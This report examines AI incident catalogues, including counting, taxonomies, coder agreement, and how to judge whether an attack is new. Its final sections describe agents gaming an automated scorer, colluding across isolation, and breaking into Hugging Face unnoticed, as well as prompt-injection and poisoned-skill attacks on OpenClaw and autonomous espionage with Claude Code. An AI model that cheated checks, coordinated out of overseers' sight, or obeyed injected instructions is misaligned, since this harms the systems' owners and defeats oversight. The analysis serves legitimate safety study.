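A bank has to report on suspicion alone, and the financial intelligence unit that receives the report can compare it with thousands of others. The AI laws make reports harder to compare. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the EU Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. Compulsory reports may therefore help regulators without adding much to any public catalogue.

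### How one registry turns reports into records

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) documents each step of how it was compiled. It covers events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this as a conflict of interest.

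They searched 17 types of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. This gave them 602 candidates. Many described the same event, so the team looked for matching identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the same company and date, or similar titles. A human curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging duplicates removed 115 candidates, about one in five, and left 487 records.

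Every record needs at least one working source and an exact quotation that establishes the event or the weakness. Another 52 leads lacked this support, so the team kept them in a separate list and left them out of all its statistics. The curator can admit one later if a source turns up. Where the original source was unavailable, the team accepted a secondary account but marked the record as medium confidence, as it did for 30 of the 487 records.

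These rules make the registry easy to check, but a record can still be false, because a quotation proves only that someone made a claim, and Kumar and colleagues did not try to reproduce the events. A second person reviewed all the records and labels but could see the first person's decisions. The review may have caught mistakes, but it does not show whether two people working separately would agree.

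The records also have gaps typical of public sources. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how any safeguards performed. In all 487, the team had to mark as unknown the level of access that the agent's tools gave it. The team searched in English and relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries for some events elsewhere.

### Why 38% is not a failure rate

Of the 487 records, 184 involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. That is 38%, and it would be easy to read it as the chance that an agent's failure hurts somebody. The breakdown by how each event became public shows why that reading is wrong:

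| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| A safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In a responsible disclosure, someone finds a weakness and tells the company so that it can fix the problem before anyone is hurt. People usually learn about a safety failure, however, because it has already done damage. The 38% is an average across these different groups, so it depends on how many records each group contains.

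The share of records with harm depends on how many responsible disclosures security researchers publish, even if agents remain equally dangerous. If researchers had published twice as many, with the same tiny share of harm, the registry would have 686 records, 186 of them with harm, and the overall share would fall to 27%. Without any responsible disclosures, it would be 63%.

A single publisher can noticeably change the share of records that involve harm. Kumar and colleagues base their claims about agents' actions on a narrower group of 336 records, in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One independent research site, run by one person, was the main source for 75 of the 336, and none of its records involved harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it reaches 40%.

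The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Autonomy may well increase the risk of harm, but these records are not enough to establish that. In the narrower group, the share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, 76 of the 83 records on assistants are responsible disclosures or research demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous systems. Among safety failures alone, all four records on assistants involved harm, as did 13 of the 16 on fully autonomous systems.

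Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how many agents were running, how many tasks they attempted and how many failures never became public. The registry has none of this information, and Kumar and colleagues say that their counts do not measure how often agents fail. They cite a precedent in aviation, where NASA collects voluntary safety reports from the industry, merges those that describe the same event, and warns that they cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen overall. The registry is better suited to finding similar past cases and to checking which kinds of failure a set of safety tests leaves out.

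### What counts, and what counts as one

The registry's total depends heavily on the definition it uses. If its editors required actual harm, as the OECD does for an incident, at most 184 of the 487 records would qualify. The excluded records would include a 2025 case in which researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything. Nobody documented any harm to a customer, so the registry records it as a demonstrated weakness.

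The totals of the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor differ for similar reasons. The monitor files hazards separately from incidents, but the monthly series that Mengesha and colleagues reproduce combines them. The monitor defines incidents more narrowly than the database does, but its combined total includes dangers that have not yet come close to hurting anyone. Comparing either figure with the database's total is therefore a poor way to judge how much harm AI is causing.

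The OECD's monitor groups news articles into clusters, while the database links published reports to an incident that its editors have accepted. If articles about the same event fell into two clusters, they would add two to the monitor's count, but they would add only one to the database's count if an editor spotted the connection.

Deciding what counts as one incident is just as difficult when everyone agrees on the facts. Kumar and colleagues give a campaign one record however many victims it has, so a case with more than 30,000 downloads by company users and others counts the same as a single deleted database. They record a weakness and a later attack that exploits it separately only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of harm. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, after a misconfiguration connected the models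 to the internet. The company counts four incidents, but someone interested in causes could reasonably count one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures as an open problem.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations per year involved AI chatbots encouraging, or failing to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had sought support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for matches. It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Of the 12 entries, six concerned individuals, three concerned safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on figures that OpenAI had released about its users.

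The number of entries rose sixfold, and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, because a company can add thousands of previously uncounted cases by releasing statistics.

A raw count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm is reported. If use and the reported share both double, the count quadruples even if the risk per use stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating the amount of use and the amount of harm separately, then comparing how fast each is growing. They treat a database's count as the minimum number of cases. When the highest plausible estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, they recommend giving no estimate.

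Comparing trends works best when reporting habits stay fairly constant, and AI companies' habits are changing quickly. Recent counts can also be incomplete, because companies may disclose incidents months after they happen. Kumar and colleagues closed their registry on 5 September 2026. Anthropic disclosed its January break-in on 9 September and the Philadelphia tip in October, so the registry's 2026 figures include neither.

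## How categories for AI failure and misuse are designed

A record of an incident is more useful when people can find similar incidents, but they look for different similarities. A developer looks for failures with the same technical cause. A security team looks for attacks that used the same method, and a regulator may care more about who was harmed, how badly and in which industry. The main choice in designing a taxonomy is therefore whether to sort by cause, method, harm, actor or affected sector.

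Most catalogues classify incidents in more than one way. AIAAIC labels its incidents by sector, technology, purpose and impact, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). Separate labels can also reveal relationships that a list sorted by harm alone would not show. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) codes 499 incidents by harm, by underlying failure and by who suffered. Most of the reported incidents arose from the way people used a system but hurt someone other than the user.

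### One mistranslation under four schemes

In October 2017 a Palestinian worker wrote "good morning" in Arabic on his Facebook page. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, according to a Haaretz article quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. The AI Incident Database lists the case as incident 72 on its *Palestinian Facebook users* page.

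*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) uses this incident to demonstrate its Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme. A coder first records the system's goal, which here is translation. The coder then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and draws on experts' knowledge of how such systems work and go wrong. From these, the coder infers a likely method, such as a type of neural network, and then likely technical causes, such as skewed training data. The coder marks each label as "known" or "potential". Haaretz reported only that Facebook used its own proprietary algorithms, so an outsider could be sure of the goal but would have to guess the method and the cause.

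Many of GMF's labels are guesses. For the first 41 incidents, coders assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes each and marked 51% of all their labels as only potential. Coders are usually least certain about the causes, which engineers most need to know.

A coder can apply the harm framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, without knowing why the software failed. Krawczyk and colleagues list the four elements it requires: someone who suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between them. In this case, they are the worker, the arrest, Facebook's translator and the police's reliance on it. The coder would record the harm as actual rather than potential, and would probably classify it as a violation of human rights. It is less clear whether the harm was "tangible", which requires observable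 injury, loss or damage. The coder would also record the sector, and could reasonably choose either social media or law enforcement.

MIT's AI Risk Repository has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The mistranslation was an unintentional error by an AI after release, but a coder who blames the police for acting on it without checking would record a human cause. The domain taxonomy has seven broad domains. The mistranslation fits misinformation, and the officers' trust in it fits human-computer interaction.

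| Scheme | Sorts by | Likely labels for incident 72 | Where coders might differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, method and technical cause | Translation (known); method and cause (potential) | Which method and which cause |
| CSET | Harm | Harm that occurred; human rights | Whether an arrest is tangible harm; which sector |
| MIT causal | Entity, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after release | Whether the police were the cause |
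| MIT domain | Type of risk | Misinformation or human-computer interaction | Which of the two |

All four sets of labels can be correct at once. A company that builds translators would learn most from GMF, and a civil liberties group from CSET. Sidhu and colleagues argue that competing taxonomies do less damage than competing legal definitions, because a definition determines who has to report, while a taxonomy only organises what people already know. The AI Incident Database hosts all four for this reason. According to its *List of taxonomies*, outside organisations contribute them and remain responsible for them.

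Nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. Krawczyk and colleagues found that basic fields such as the title and date are nearly always complete, but that the taxonomy fields are often empty. A search for translation failures by GMF label will therefore miss any that nobody has labelled.

### Numbers that outlast categories

If people can reasonably disagree about where an entry belongs, someone will eventually move it. Computer security keeps track of entries that move by identifying them separately from classifying them. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly reported software flaw a number made up of a year and a serial number. A separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), describes general types of weakness. An analyst links a flaw to a type and changes the link if it turns out to be wrong. The flaw keeps its number, so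 every patch note and warning that cites it still refers to the right flaw.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also numbers its reports separately from their categories. Report AVID-2025-R0002 describes a model that rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The report's categories, including "Bias/Discrimination" and "Group Fairness", have their own codes, so AVID could replace them without renumbering the report. Likewise, the AI Incident Database files a spell of nonsensical answers from ChatGPT in February 2024 as incident 642, with GMF and MIT labels attached, and its editors could remove both without changing the incident's number.

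In April 2026, MITRE reorganised ATT&CK, which groups attackers' techniques by goal. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that it split one of these goals, "Defense Evasion", into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". A security team that had filed its detectors under technique numbers could keep the numbers and update the headings, but a team that had filed them only under "Defense Evasion" had to go through them one by one.

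Financial typologies are weaker here. FinCEN's keyword "Funnel Account" names both the method and its category. If FinCEN later split funnel accounts into two typologies, someone would have to reread the old reports to reclassify them.

A retired entry should also keep its number. In October 2026 MITRE brought back a technique for attacking mobile phones that it had last included nine major versions earlier, according to its *Updates* (2026). If MITRE had reassigned the technique's number in the meantime, records from the two periods would have conflicted.

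Categories also need identifiers, because two schemes may use the same word, such as "privacy", to mean different things. A policy on the AI Incident Database's test site asks contributors to give each category a unique identifier and, ideally, to make their scheme mappable to others. Golpayegani and colleagues found, however, that most taxonomies of AI risk exist only as text in research papers, and they single out AVID's taxonomy for its machine-readable format.

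### Why evidence needs its own label

Two techniques can belong in the same category even though criminals use one every week and the other has only ever worked in a university laboratory. MITRE added a field to ATLAS in September 2025 to separate them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of "technique maturity":

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
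- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A field recording whether attackers are known to have exploited a weakness matters more in AI catalogues than in ordinary security catalogues. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) points out that CVE covers flaws found in the wild, while many weaknesses in AI models are well known but nobody knows whether attackers exploit them. A catalogue that left out weaknesses with no known exploitation would warn people too late, but one that included them without a label would mix real and untested threats, as FATF's AI scenarios do.

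The evidence for a technique can also change while its category stays the same. When a criminal first uses a technique that researchers had only demonstrated, an editor should be able to raise its maturity rating without changing the rest of the entry. If "theoretical attacks" were a category, the editor would have to move the entry, and anyone tracking that category would see a drop in theoretical attacks that was caused by a new crime.

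The three levels don't measure how common or how old a technique is. One real incident is enough for "realized", so a technique that an attacker invented and used last week would qualify, while a decade-old laboratory attack could still be "feasible". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) nevertheless describes a new filter on the ATLAS website as a way to separate emerging threats from mature ones. The levels also differ from GMF's "known" and "potential", which record how sure a coder is about a label. It can be certain that an attack happened even when nobody outside the company knows how it worked.

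### Categories that go out of date

A taxonomy has to stay the same long enough for people to compare one year with the next, but it also has to change when the technology does. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorted incidents by technology and predated transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". The scheme's editors could keep adding categories, but each addition would make comparisons harder. If they had a category for chatbots, added one for agents in 2025 and didn't reclassify the old entries, their figures would show no incidents caused by agents before 2025, even if some of the old chatbot entries were about agents.

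GMF's designers chose open tags to keep it current, so coders can add a goal, method or cause whenever they need one. However, an incident from 2022 may lack a tag only because nobody had thought of that tag yet.

A category's name will probably last longer if it describes a behaviour rather than a product. MITRE's ATLAS had a technique called "LLM Plugin Compromise", named after the add-ons that connected early chatbots to other services. Attackers could still turn a model's tools against its user after plugins fell out of favour, and in September 2025 MITRE kept the entry but renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

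Harms change more slowly than technologies, since people lost money and liberty because of faulty software long before transformers. Even so, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, found harms that expert schemes had missed or lumped together. They used a language model to find about 575,000 posts on AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They then had the model build categories from those posts without showing it any existing taxonomy. The resulting 12 categories and 47 subcategories cover the risks experts had already listed and also distinguish several kinds of privacy violation. The posts also showed growing concern about harms such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

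Using a model to select Reddit posts is a good way to find missing categories but a poor way to measure how common they are. In a sample that Rowe and colleagues checked, only 70% of the selected posts concerned AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public.

A sensible compromise is to fix a few broad categories, let the finer ones change, and recode old entries whenever they do. Recoding used to take a lot of work, but language models like the one behind MIT's tracker have made it much easier. When MIT compared newer models with the one it was using, the models differed in accuracy and in how often they gave the same answer twice. If a catalogue's maintainers switch models but use the new one only for new entries, the switch may create an apparent trend. They should recode all the entries at once and keep the old labels for comparison.

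### Measuring whether coders agree

A category is of little use if different people put different cases in it. Researchers test this by having two coders label the same incidents separately. The share of matching labels makes agreement look better than it is, because two people who chose at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

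Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into categories A and B. Both choose A for 60 incidents and B for 20, and they disagree about the other 20, with each choosing A for half of those. They agree on 80% of incidents, and each puts 70% in A. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would both have picked A 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and B 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), for an expected agreement of 58%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance (80% − 58% = 22 points) divided by the most possible (100% − 58% = 42 points), or about 0.52. This is "moderate" agreement on the scale that most researchers use, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect" and which *SoK* (2026) reproduces.

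When a category is rare, kappa can be low even if coders agree on most incidents. If two coders each find five cases of deception among 100 incidents but pick entirely different ones, they agree on 90 incidents, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The low kappa fairly reflects their ability to recognise deception, but someone who saw only the 90% would think the category worked well.

Published figures for agreement between coders on AI taxonomies are mostly high. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents into 12 "failure modes", or ways that interaction between people and AI agents breaks down. Two coders separately labelled 139 of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93 for cases where users did not know they were dealing with an AI, or what role it was playing, and 0.74 for cases where an agent's behaviour drifts over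 time. A single conversation can reveal that a chatbot claims to be a therapist, but drift only appears when someone compares an agent's behaviour over weeks, which news reports rarely allow.

Agreement was highest, with a kappa of 0.95, for the choice between low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues used only two levels because incident reports seldom supported finer ones. Coarse categories are easier to agree on, but they may omit important distinctions. For example, an agent whose user approves a plan in advance is in the same group as one whose user sees only a summary afterwards, although the first user could have stopped a mistake.

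The same two researchers had developed the categories, over more than 16 rounds of revision. Their agreement shows that they understood the categories in the same way, but someone working only from the written definitions might agree with them less often.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four causes of breakdowns in AI services, but the check covered only 31 incidents, so the uncertainty is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) did more to keep its second coder independent, providing only the definitions and the incident descriptions. The second coder matched the author on all 20 incidents, for a kappa of 1.00. That is too few incidents to support the paper's claim of strong evidence that its six classes are unambiguous, because two coders who disagreed about one case in seven would still match on all 20 about 5% of the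 time. The second coder had also written a work that the paper cites.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a larger test. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which coders checked a random 150. Agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. The gap is unsurprising given incident 72, where anyone can see that police arrested a man but few people know why the translator made its mistake.

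Language models can now match human coders on some schemes. MIT found that several models agreed with people on severity, domain and cause at least as well as people agreed with each other, without any changes to the instructions. The models fell just short on the finer subdomains. Where a model did much worse, MIT rewrote its instructions until it reached the human level, which can make a model look better than it is. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses a model to identify the work tasks that AI was doing in each incident. Agreement between the model and the researchers, measured by kappa, rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined the instructions. Both figures come from the same 100 incidents, so the model might well score lower on new ones.

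High agreement does not show that a taxonomy reflects what goes wrong in the world. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks with a ranking drawn from incidents. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, was 0.20, with a range from −0.16 to 0.57, so chance could explain the match. Three of the 20 risks could not be measured from incidents. The experts may still be right, because public incident data has large gaps, but the data gives their ranking little support.

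### Testing whether the categories are complete

Even if coders agree, a taxonomy may lack a category for something important. Wang and colleagues checked theirs for gaps by looking for incidents that their search had missed. The search had retrieved 979 possible agent failures from 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They drew a random sample of 280 from the remaining 2,775 records and found 23 that should have been included. All 23 fitted the existing 12 modes, so the team concluded that its taxonomy was "saturated", meaning that further cases would not add categories.

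The test is useful but not very demanding. If the same share of the other records qualified, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the total. If one in eight of those incidents needed a new category, there would still be about a 5% chance that a sample of 23 contained none that did.

Broad categories also make the test easier to pass. The largest mode, "boundary violation", covers 261 of the 695 incidents, and almost anything an agent does without permission would fit it. Its incidents include an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, an agent that bought a dozen eggs when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, and a coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work.

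*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) tests MIT's taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk against what people actually did after incidents, as described in 6,893 news articles. MIT had compiled 831 measures from 13 published frameworks and sorted them into four categories with 23 subcategories. To cover the responses in the articles, the researchers had to add four categories and nine subcategories. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) fell outside the original taxonomy.

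The four new categories were corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and "avoidance and denial". The original taxonomy understandably left out the last one, since no framework recommends denial to companies. It is debatable whether denial belongs in a taxonomy of mitigation, so part of the 40% reflects a broader idea of what to count.

The results differ largely because of where the test cases came from. Wang and colleagues built their categories from incidents and tested them on more incidents from the same two databases. MIT built its categories from advice, and Popchanovska and colleagues tested them on behaviour. Testing a taxonomy on a kind of source its designers did not use is more likely to reveal its gaps.

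Neither test reveals much about methods that don't exist yet. A sample of past cases can show that a scheme covers past incidents, but developers keep giving AI systems new abilities and attackers look for new ways to use them. A taxonomy from 2016 could have passed the same test on every incident known at the time and still had no place for an agent that deletes a database. Wang and colleagues accept that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led them to different categories, since about 65% of their incidents involved low autonomy.

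A better test would build categories from older incidents and count how many later ones did not fit. Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents run from 2016 to 2026, so a team could build the categories from those up to 2023 and test them on the rest. Even that would only show how well the scheme had coped with one period of change. Wang and colleagues think a thirteenth mode is most likely to be needed when agents act for people whose interests conflict, and none of their incidents involved that situation.

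## How to decide whether a method is new

When an unfamiliar case arrives, an editor has to decide whether it belongs under an existing entry or needs its own. People may call a case new because they have not seen the gang, the software or that kind of victim before. A defender mainly wants to know whether existing checks will still work.

A procedure for deciding can therefore rest on three questions. The editor finds the closest existing entry, meaning one with a similar aim and similar actions, and asks:

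- Would the indicators in the entry catch this case?
- Would the countermeasures in the entry stop it?
- Does the case need a capability or a kind of access that the entry does not assume?

This is a synthesis of published criteria, not a standard that any catalogue has adopted. It has five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Do the indicators catch it? | Do the countermeasures stop it? | New capability or access? | What the editor does |
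|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Yes | Yes | No | Counts the case under the entry |
| Variant | Yes | Yes | None that weakens the defences | Adds the new detail as an example |
| New subtype | At least one of the two fails | At least one of the two fails | Usually not | Writes a sub-entry with its own indicators or countermeasures |
| New combination of known steps | Each step, but not reliably the whole | Each step, but not reliably the whole | Often, to join the steps | Records the sequence and links it to the existing entries |
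| New pattern | No | No | Yes | Opens a provisional entry and looks for more cases |

If an existing entry's indicators and countermeasures both still work for a case, the case is a repeat or a variant, even if its tools are modern. If either fails, the editor checks whether existing entries separately cover all the steps. If they do, the case is a new combination. If they don't, it is a new pattern only if the indicators and countermeasures both fail and the case needs a new capability. Otherwise, it is a subtype.

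The funnel account, with its couriers, distant branches and quick wire transfers, can illustrate all five. A second gang that does the same thing in Texas is a repeat. A gang that gathers the money from several funnel accounts before withdrawing it is a variant, because a bank can still detect it from deposits made far from where the account is held. Loading the money onto prepaid cards would be a new subtype, because the scheme otherwise works the same way but a rule that looks for cash deposits would miss it. A gang that tricked romance scam victims into acting as couriers would be combining two known methods. A bank that checked only for funnel accounts might let these couriers through, because they would be honest people who believed their own explanation. A new pattern might involve AI agents that ran thousands of accounts, with payments too small to trigger any rule and no couriers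 to question.

The questions are about what the entry lists, so one defender's failure to detect a case does not make the method new. A bank that never switched on its funnel account rule, for example, will miss an ordinary funnel account. The procedure also leaves out how much damage a case did, since a repeat of a known pattern can ruin more people than a new one. It requires entries that list indicators and countermeasures, but most records in the Agent Incident Registry do not even establish how any safeguards performed.

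### MITRE's criteria for ATT&CK

MITRE explains the reasoning behind its own decisions in *MITRE ATT&CK*, a design document by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised 2020). An editor has the same three choices as in F3, MITRE's fraud framework: add a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen an existing entry. Strom and colleagues ask whether defenders would need a different way to detect the behaviour and a different way to prevent it, and they compare the components a technique requires, such as files and permissions. These considerations closely match the three questions above.

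Two examples show how MITRE decides whether a method needs its own entry. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands through a badly secured web page so that the database runs them. It is very common and has its own automated tools, but defenders detect and prevent its many forms in much the same ways. MITRE therefore treats it as a detail of a broader technique, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". In process injection, an attacker hides malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. Defenders need live data on running programs to catch it, and it is hard to block because legitimate software does similar things. MITRE gives process injection its own entry, with the different ways of doing it as sub-techniques. Attackers use both methods widely, so the difference in defence explains why MITRE treats them differently.

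MITRE also considers the attacker's aim, which is covered in the search for the closest entry rather than in the three questions. An intruder may type the same command to delete files whether they want to cover their tracks or cripple a business. ATT&CK has separate entries for the two because a defender would look for different things before and after each.

The biggest difference is that MITRE's three choices do not include a new combination. ATT&CK's techniques describe individual actions, and MITRE records a whole operation separately as a "campaign". In October 2026, for example, MITRE added a campaign for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A campaign records one operation well but does not describe a general method. If ten groups combine the same steps in the same new way, MITRE records ten campaigns, and someone still has to notice what they have in common.

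### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Anthropic's study of accounts it banned for cyber misuse is a good test because it compares many cases with one established catalogue. Guru and colleagues summarised the activity of each of the 832 accounts, identified the techniques and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. All 13,873 resulting observations fitted existing categories, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of the goals in that version.

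Most of the activity was familiar. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Under the procedure, most such cases are probably repeats or variants, because malware that a model helped to write still has to get into a computer and run there, where defenders already look for it. The most common techniques changed little over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in each half. In a talk listed on MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary similarly argued that attackers in general have relied on the same small set of techniques for years, and that new technology creates an illusion of change.

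The most dangerous actor in the study, GTG-1002, fits this pattern less well. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, almost twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the range of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

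GTG-1002 looked ordinary because a technique count records what an attacker did, but not who chose each step or the order and speed of the steps. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to freely available security-testing tools, and the model ran the tools itself, interpreted the results and decided what to do next. An attacker who asked a chatbot for help with the same 30 techniques and typed in every command by hand over several weeks would have an identical entry in the study, although GTG-1002 could attack many more targets at once.

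GTG-1002 is best classified as a new combination of known steps. Logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting a flaw in a network service and packing up stolen files all have ATT&CK entries, and they probably leave similar traces whether a person or a model gives the commands. But a defender who expects hours between steps may respond too late. The entries also don't cover attackers whose software can choose the next step by itself. Guru and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion, want MITRE to add categories that span existing techniques and describe how an attacker combines them. Anthropic is developing its own signals for this kind of autonomous activity.

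ATT&CK has changed since the version used in the study. MITRE released version 19 five weeks before Anthropic published the study. According to Hermes Codex, a third-party site, that version added techniques and campaigns that document attackers' use of AI in live operations. Version 20 followed in October with more AI-related techniques. Some of what the study found missing may therefore have an identifier now.

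Which techniques an account used mattered more than how many. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a breached network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk as well. An editor who judged novelty or danger by counting entries would have missed this too.

These results warrant caution. They come from one company, which could not see what the same people did with other models. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to map, so the perfect fit partly reflects how they chose the sample. ATT&CK's categories are also broad enough that an observation can fit one even when the category omits the feature that made the observation unusual.

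The risk score is Anthropic's own as well. It adds up the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Attackers who hand more of the work to Claude therefore tend to score higher by design, so it is less surprising that the top scorer handed over the most. Guru and colleagues found that the ranking barely changed when they removed technical sophistication, but that check does not address the model's contribution. The case for treating orchestration as the distinguishing feature of the most dangerous actors also depends heavily on one group.

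### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer and online accounts without constant supervision. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) reported on four security cases involving it from a ten-day period. MITRE mapped them to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI, and announced seven new techniques that it called unique to OpenClaw. It also found that all the techniques were fairly mature, since someone had demonstrated them or used them in a real attack elsewhere. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "new" means new to the catalogue rather than new to attackers.

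Applying the procedure to the four cases gives a more modest answer than "new" for most of them:

| Case | What researchers found or showed | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control panels | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet, and an outsider could read stored passwords and give the agent orders | Variant |
| Poisoned skill | An add-on with a hidden instruction could get the agent to run an attacker's code | New subtype |
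| One-click takeover | A single link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and reach the host computer | New combination |
| Remote control through a web page | Hidden instructions on a page could lodge in the agent's future prompts and let an attacker keep sending it commands | New combination |

Administrators left control panels open to the internet long before AI agents existed. Closing off public access would have stopped the attack, so the case is a variant. The consequences were worse than usual because the agent held passwords for many other services, but a method isn't new just because it does more damage.

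The poisoned skill is a stronger candidate for a new method because the indicators for a tampered program may fail to detect it. The harmful part is a written request that the agent obeys, so a scanner that looks for malicious code might find nothing wrong. The route to the victim is old, since harmful things have been hidden in trusted add-ons before. This add-on had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

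How new the skill is also depends on the catalogue. ATLAS already has an entry for tampered AI software, which assumes that the victim runs an AI system, so the skill fits there as a subtype. A catalogue that covers only conventional programs would have no entry that assumes a computer that carries out written requests, so the skill could count as a new pattern there. An editor who announces a new method should say which catalogue it is new to.

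The other two attacks chain together steps that ATLAS describes separately. The classification of at least the one-click takeover has to be provisional, because MITRE lists the countermeasures for three of its steps (the malicious link, the change of settings and the escape to the host computer) as still under investigation. Until somebody works out what stops those steps in general, nobody can say whether the existing countermeasures are enough. Fixing the flaw, which has a CVE number, would stop this attack but not necessarily the next one that combines different settings.

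### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is harder to classify because no human attacker planned it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway.

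The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised large joint projects to fool the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR believes they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, rather than steal the answers.

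Hugging Face's security staff and OpenAI's safety staff could reasonably label this incident differently. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion. The agents used methods familiar from human attackers, such as finding login details they were not meant to have, but hundreds of them worked together. A catalogue of intrusions would probably list the attack as a new combination of known steps.

For OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident was an AI failure, and the closest existing entry would be something like "model cheats on a test". Its indicators would be signs of cheating in one agent's record, but much of the planning here took place in messages between agents. The obvious countermeasure, running each agent separately, did not keep them apart. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that existing safeguards failed. The entry would also describe one model acting alone, whereas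 this incident involved hundreds that could share discoveries and assign work. All three answers point to a new pattern, which an editor might call unsanctioned cooperation between agents.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That is a serious failure of monitoring, but it is not evidence that the method was new, because a company can miss a familiar problem it isn't watching for.

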